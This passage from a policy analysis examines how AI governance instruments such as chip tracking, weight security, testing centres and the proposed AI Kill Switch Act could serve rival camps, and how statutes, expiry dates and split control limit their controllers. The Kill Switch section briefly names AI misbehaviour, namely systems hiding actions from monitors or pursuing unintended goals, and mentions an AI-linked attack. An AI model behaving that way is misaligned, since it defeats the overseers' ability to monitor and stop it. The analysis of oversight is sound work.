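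| Chip location tracking | *Check that countries obey a halt* | *Limit the chips used for research* | Find smuggled chips | *Replace export bans with location checks* |
| Weight security | Keep dangerous models from spreading | Slow down with less fear of theft | Stop rivals from copying models | Protect companies' property |
| Shutdown authority | *Stop frontier training everywhere* | Suspend a model after an incident | Stop a model that threatens infrastructure | Reassure customers that faulty systems can be stopped |

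National-lead advocates could use all five instruments as they stand, while halt advocates could use only one, mainly because the United States already has export controls and intelligence agencies but no treaty or law for halting AI. This pattern would change if officials published more test results and incident reports. Halt advocates could then use them to campaign, and light-touch advocates could cite them when the results were reassuring.

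**Model testing.** A test favours whoever chooses what it measures and sees the results. The American cyber test is classified, so it mostly helps security officials. In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Halt and pacing advocates would learn much more from these tests about the dangers they fear. Regulators would still need the power to act on a bad result, which is why Amodei also wants them to be able to block a model's training or release.

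Eric Capuano of the security company Black Hills wants developers to report incidents in enough detail for others to learn how to detect similar attacks. In Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?* he points out that people learned to fight ransomware from accounts of real incidents, not from tests before release. Secret reports would help the government and perhaps the companies it chose to warn, while public ones would help defenders everywhere but also people planning similar attacks. Officials would therefore probably have to delay or edit some public reports.

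PauseAI campaigners, who want an international ban on building superintelligent AI, think governments have already built part of what such a ban would require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it can disable them remotely. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* therefore argues that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". It also treats existing export controls on these machines as a useful choke point, although the Netherlands imposed them mainly to slow China's chip industry.

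This shows that halt advocates could benefit from instruments designed for a national lead, but they would need several further steps. Disabling ASML's machines would stop factories from making new chips, but people could still train AI on old ones. PauseAI therefore also wants governments to locate AI chips, change the software that runs on them, and license their use through a new body. Tracking would help governments locate the chips, although owners might disable it or fake a chip's location. The controls would have to bind American companies as well as Chinese ones, and China would have to believe that they did.

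The Chip Security Act, one of three bills on chip exports that Amodei supports, aims to make exported chips report their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but it would not cover chips that never leave the United States. Even complete tracking would not show what people were doing with the chips. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It contrasts this with Cold War arms treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count and banned only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Pacing advocates who wanted input limits would therefore also need inspections or special hardware.

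All four groups could use **weight security** immediately, but it takes time and work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports, and improving security was one reason it delayed training. Amodei's proposed law would have testers try to steal companies' model weights. Security rules favour companies that keep their models private, since a company cannot secure weights it has published. Light-touch advocates who like open models would therefore have reason to oppose a rule that applied to every developer.

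### The AI Kill Switch Act

A shutdown authority depends most on its exact wording. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order and that officials would have no direct access to its servers.

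The sponsors introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The official record lists it as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Its supporters want different things from it. One backer quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office calls it "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate", arguing that developers who can stop their systems will be able to sell them for more demanding work. Another wants humans to always be able to "say stop". Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists the campaign group ControlAI among the supporters and reports Moran's assurance that the aim is not to slow innovation.

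The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the developer sells access to the system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so later officials could make the bill apply to many more companies or to very few.

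The secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Others are much easier to find, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Someone determined to find an incident could probably find one in a widely used model, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

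Halt advocates would get much less from the bill than its name suggests. Its list of actions covers stopping a model from answering requests, cutting off users and shutting the model down, but not stopping a training run. The bill also seems to leave out models that a company uses only internally, and automated AI research would probably be done with such models. Incidents during structured testing do not count either. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in a test of OpenAI's models, so lawyers could dispute whether it would have qualified. The bill's text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, although Reason reports that critics call the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the attack.

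The bill gives the executive more than it gives halt advocates. After an incident, the secretary could order a developer to suspend an account that officials had identified as likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service. The order would have no expiry date, and breaking it could cost $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which gave the government the benefit of the doubt over Anthropic.

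The bill offers some protection against abuse by requiring the secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and to report each order to Congress. But all three officials serve under the same president, and the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also exempts the companies' confidential submissions, including the incident reports they must file within 15 days, from freedom of information laws. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the secretary had shut down a model because it was dangerous or because it was politically inconvenient.

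### What would show a general tendency

The chip controls and the testing centre exist, but most of the other examples here are proposals. Proposals show what people hope or fear and what a law would permit, but not what officials would do after ten years and two changes of government.

Researchers could test the four answers by listing AI instruments as governments create them, before their effects are known, and following them through several elections in several countries. They would need to compare each instrument with a similar place or period without it. If capacity serves a national lead, researchers should find that officials use it more as foreign rivals catch up, whichever party governs. If it serves restriction, they should find that agencies with more staff and powers block or delay more models, even when the danger has not grown. If it serves the largest developers, they should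 find that those companies' market share rises after new rules. If it serves executive power, they should find that its use changes soon after a new leader takes office and that courts and legislatures rarely reverse the change.

A handful of cases would not be enough to show that instruments tend to serve one camp. Suppose each instrument ended up serving one of the four camps at random, with equal chances. With five instruments, some camp would still get at least three of them 41% of the time. With twenty, some camp would get at least twelve only about 0.4% of the time, so that result would be much harder to attribute to chance.

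Even this calculation overstates the strength of the present evidence, because it treats the cases as independent when most of the American ones changed under the same president. Many cases also fit several explanations. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to China can extend the national lead, protect American developers from Chinese competitors and give the president something to bargain with. Researchers would need internal documents or several changes of government to separate those explanations.

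## Whether an instrument's purpose can be fixed in advance

A coalition that is unsure who will control an instrument can try to limit what the controller may do by writing restrictions into the law that creates the instrument. American legislators have long done this with federal agencies, and political scientists disagree about how well it works.

### How procedures steer an agency

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use an agency's procedures to hold it to the deal they made when they created it. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), they explain why legislators cannot rely on correcting the agency after it strays.

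Suppose a law lets officials delay training runs. The House wants delays of twelve months, the Senate six and the president three. Each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure, and they agree on five. Officials then impose only three. Congress cannot restore the deal unless the president signs or it overrides his veto, and he has no reason to sign because three months is what he wanted. If officials imposed ten months instead, the House would block a return to five. If they imposed two, all three would want a longer delay, but the president would still reject five. He would have accepted up to six months when the alternative was no delay, but he will accept no more than four when the alternative is two.

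Legislators who know exactly what they want can write it into the law. If knowledge of the problem is changing too fast for that, McCubbins and colleagues think legislators can instead decide which groups an agency has to take seriously. They can make companies prove that a product is safe, as American law does for drugs, or make the agency prove that it is dangerous. They can give the agency enough money to do its own research, so that it depends less on what industry tells it. They can also make it announce its plans and invite comments, so that groups the plans would hurt have time to alert friendly politicians. The agency then runs on "autopilot", changing its policies mainly when the groups it was built to serve change their minds.

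This might help a coalition defer its disagreement about purpose, because members could agree on who gets a hearing without agreeing on what the agency should decide. But they would probably argue about procedure instead, because a rule that companies must prove their models safe would favour halt advocates, and the opposite rule would favour light-touch advocates. The evidence for the theory is also uncertain. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, in the *American Political Science Review*, tested it on public comments about a reform of how Medicare pays doctors and reported results that contradicted it.

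Terry Moe was more pessimistic in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He thought that an agency's supporters, knowing they may lose the next election, protect it with rigid rules they would never choose if they only wanted it to work well. Its opponents usually have enough votes to demand a say in its design, and they ask for appeals, delays and ways for politicians to interfere. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, quotes him as calling these opponents "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". The president then adds arrangements of his own.

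An AI coalition should ask who is proposing each safeguard. Someone who favors light regulation may want three bodies to approve every order because they fear abuse, or because three bodies will seldom agree and few orders would be issued.

### A mandate in statute

Howard Lutnick replaced the American testing centre's purpose by press release, which a minister could not do if the purpose were written into statute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

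Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would add audits and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Advocates of halting or pacing AI development would like these additions, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

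A president can get around a statutory purpose by appointing people who do not believe in it, or by moving the staff elsewhere. Courts can also change what it means. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress said it wanted to "protect and enhance" the nation's air. Environmental groups argued that officials therefore could not let clean air get much dirtier, even in places that easily met the new limits, and in 1972 a judge agreed. McCubbins and colleagues think that few legislators had expected this, but that enough of them liked the result to make it impossible to undo. Courts could also read a mandate to "assess the risks of advanced AI" in a way its drafters did not expect.

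A mandate also takes a long time to pass or amend, although it can include deadlines that speed up the work it requires. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, and the bill is before two House committees. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, after which a developer could release its model even if the review was unfinished. The deadline protects companies from endless reviews, but a president who disliked the law could leave the reviewers too short of staff to finish in time.

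### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the people who hold a power to ask for it again. The best-known American test of this is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

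Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 law tightened the rules on FBI searches but also widened the range of companies that have to cooperate.

In 2026 Congress let the law lapse. House Democrats refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was President Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence, and nineteen Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Locke Step reports in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the House voted 218 to 198 against even a three-week extension. The expiry date let legislators withhold a power because they distrusted the person who would control it, as a nervous coalition would want.

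Yet the surveillance continued. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a court approves the programme once a year, and that collection may continue until that approval runs out, even if the law behind it has lapsed. The current approval lasts until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* adds that Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. An expiry date on an AI law should therefore also cover the orders officials have already made under it, or a suspension could stay in force after the power to impose it has expired.

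Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January by adding it to the annual defence bill. Legislators would then have to accept it or vote against military funding. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favours acting now because he expects the new majorities to pass "a very different 702". In early December Congress still had not renewed the law, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defence bill was in danger of failing for the first time in decades.

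Expiry dates don't slow officials down while a power is in force, but renewals take up time Congress could spend on other things. Expiry dates also favour whoever prefers what happens after expiry. A light-touch advocate would be glad to see a power to delay training expire, while a halt advocate would have to win the same vote every few years, perhaps for decades. An expiry date can also help those who want more regulation. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would override state AI laws for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, states could regulate again.

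### Control split between bodies

Dividing an instrument between several bodies stops one official from redirecting it alone. Congress did this with workplace safety in 1970. It had the Labor Department write and enforce rules, but gave research to a separate institute and appeals to an independent three-member commission. Moe saw this division as a concession that business had won from the trade unions.

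The arrangement has protected employers from an overzealous department, but it also led the department and the commission to argue for years over whose reading of a rule should prevail, until the Supreme Court sided with the department in 1991. A president can also disable part of such a system by leaving seats empty. The commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president may also be able to dismiss the members of many such bodies.

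Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would divide the NSA director's control of the government's classified cyber test. Government-funded research centres would assess the standard independently, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She admits this would take extra time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and trained staff. They don't depend on AI companies for money, which should help them to be impartial, but several depend on the Department of War, so they would restrain a careless official better than a determined one.

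Splitting control can reduce an instrument's value. In the worked example of a single government, suppose three bodies must all approve the instrument's use, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so in time when there is real danger. The chance that all three approve in time is then only 51%, and the instrument's value falls from 13 to about 5.7. A group that fears a hostile controller might gladly accept that loss, but one that expects AI to become dangerous very suddenly might not.

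### Powers limited to information

In November 2026, House Republicans proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a body limited to gathering information. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent more of them. It could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not be used to hold anyone liable. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation, and they would have to publish their criteria for choosing cases.

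The United States tried something similar in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board with members from government and industry and no power to compel anyone. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, and Microsoft promised to improve its security. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies.

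That board did useful work without coercing anybody, but officials could end it easily because no law had created it. The ROOT CAUSE Act would fix that weakness, but it would not stop other officials from using the board's findings to justify an order under another law. In an emergency that required stopping a model, the government would have to find the power to do so elsewhere.

### Publication duties

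A duty to publish makes it harder for whoever controls an instrument to hide inconvenient results. Surveillance law, for example, requires the government to declassify important rulings of the surveillance court. One opinion from 2022, released a year later, revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Without that opinion, advocates of a warrant requirement would have had a much weaker case.

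The government can also miss the deadline. The court issued another critical ruling on 17 March 2026, and the law required officials to declassify it by 13 September. By mid-November they had not done so, and Congress was considering whether to renew the law before the public could read the ruling. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which argues for reform, adds that analysts had used filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording these as searches. The searches were therefore left out of both the audits and the yearly count.

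A law on AI testing would need to close similar gaps. If it required officials to publish every "evaluation", they could avoid publishing some tests by calling them something else. The law would also need an exception for findings that would help attackers, and preferably someone outside the White House would decide when it applied. Publication need not delay the tests, but removing dangerous details from reports takes time, and companies might share less information if they expected it to be published.

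### International boards

No president alone could redirect an international body. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has drafted an agreement for the global halt it wants, with the United States and China among the members. A technical body could change the limits on computing power and research immediately if waiting were dangerous. Its changes would last for 30 days unless a council objected. No government has adopted the agreement.

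Countries could still evade a treaty by leaving it. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite years of inspections and threats. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by making a departing country spend twelve months helping to disable its large collections of AI chips. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, the other members could still impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or even seize its hardware. This might work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but it is much harder to imagine anyone enforcing it against the United States or China.

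The technical body could act quickly once it existed, but creating it would be slow. The nuclear treaty took about five years to go from first drafts in 1965 to entry into force, and governments may have less time with AI.

### Precision brings back the disagreement

MIRI's draft has a clear purpose, so most advocates of a national lead or light-touch regulation would refuse to support it. A vaguer text would attract more supporters but bind the controller less. The more precisely the founders define a purpose, the sooner they have to settle the disagreement they meant to postpone.

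Legislators can be precise when enough of them want the same thing. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several chip bills that might go into the defence bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, removing the discretion that let Trump sell exceptions. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. This is encouraging for national-lead advocates, but it is little evidence of whether Congress would write halt advocates' purpose into law.

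Limits on a controller help a coalition only if they remove more of what its members fear than of what they hope for. In the earlier example of two rival groups, each stood to gain 15 from a friendly controller and lose 25 to a hostile one, so they could not both benefit. A rule that cut the loss to 5 and the gain to 12 would make a deal possible. But if the use one group fears is the use the other wants, banning it reduces the loss and the gain by similar amounts, and the groups are no closer to agreeing.

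### Agreeing on what officials may not do

The most promising limits are therefore bans on uses that no group openly wants. A coalition might be able to agree to forbid several uses without deciding which others to permit.

Trump's June order on AI testing already contains a ban of this kind, stating that the framework does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. But the ban limits only what officials can do under that framework. It did not stop them from using export controls to restrict models, and Gottheimer's bill would create a mandatory review alongside the framework. A useful ban has to cover the prohibited act, whichever law officials rely on.

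Suppose Congress put the testing centre into law and added these prohibitions:

- nobody may change a finding for political or commercial reasons;
- nobody may give a company's confidential test data to its competitors;
- nobody may use the centre's results to punish a company for what it says in public;
- the centre may not order a company to delay a model.

All four groups could probably accept the first three. Halt advocates would dislike the last, but it would leave them no worse off, since the centre has never had that power. They could still ask Congress to give it to another body later.

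Some of these bans would be easier to enforce than others. A company ordered to delay its model would know and could go to court, but outsiders might never learn that someone had altered a finding. Enforcing the ban on punishment requires proving a motive, which was hard in Anthropic's case. Congress could make this easier by requiring the centre to treat every company alike, for example by running the same tests on all comparable models and releasing the results together.

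But these prohibitions would not have stopped the White House from removing the centre's director, taking its senior staff or ending its public reports. A duty to publish would have protected the reports better, especially if someone outside the White House had to approve each exception.

Bans on certain uses protect people who fear that a controller will do too much. Halt advocates mainly fear that the controller will do nothing, so they need duties as well as bans. The other groups could probably accept a duty to test and publish. They would find it much harder to accept a duty for officials to stop training when a model reached a certain level of danger, because that would settle in advance what the instrument is for.

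Prohibitions would be even less useful for a power to delay training. The four groups might agree to bar officials from selling exemptions or sparing a favoured company. They would still disagree about how long a delay may last, and would have to settle the limit themselves or leave it to the controller.
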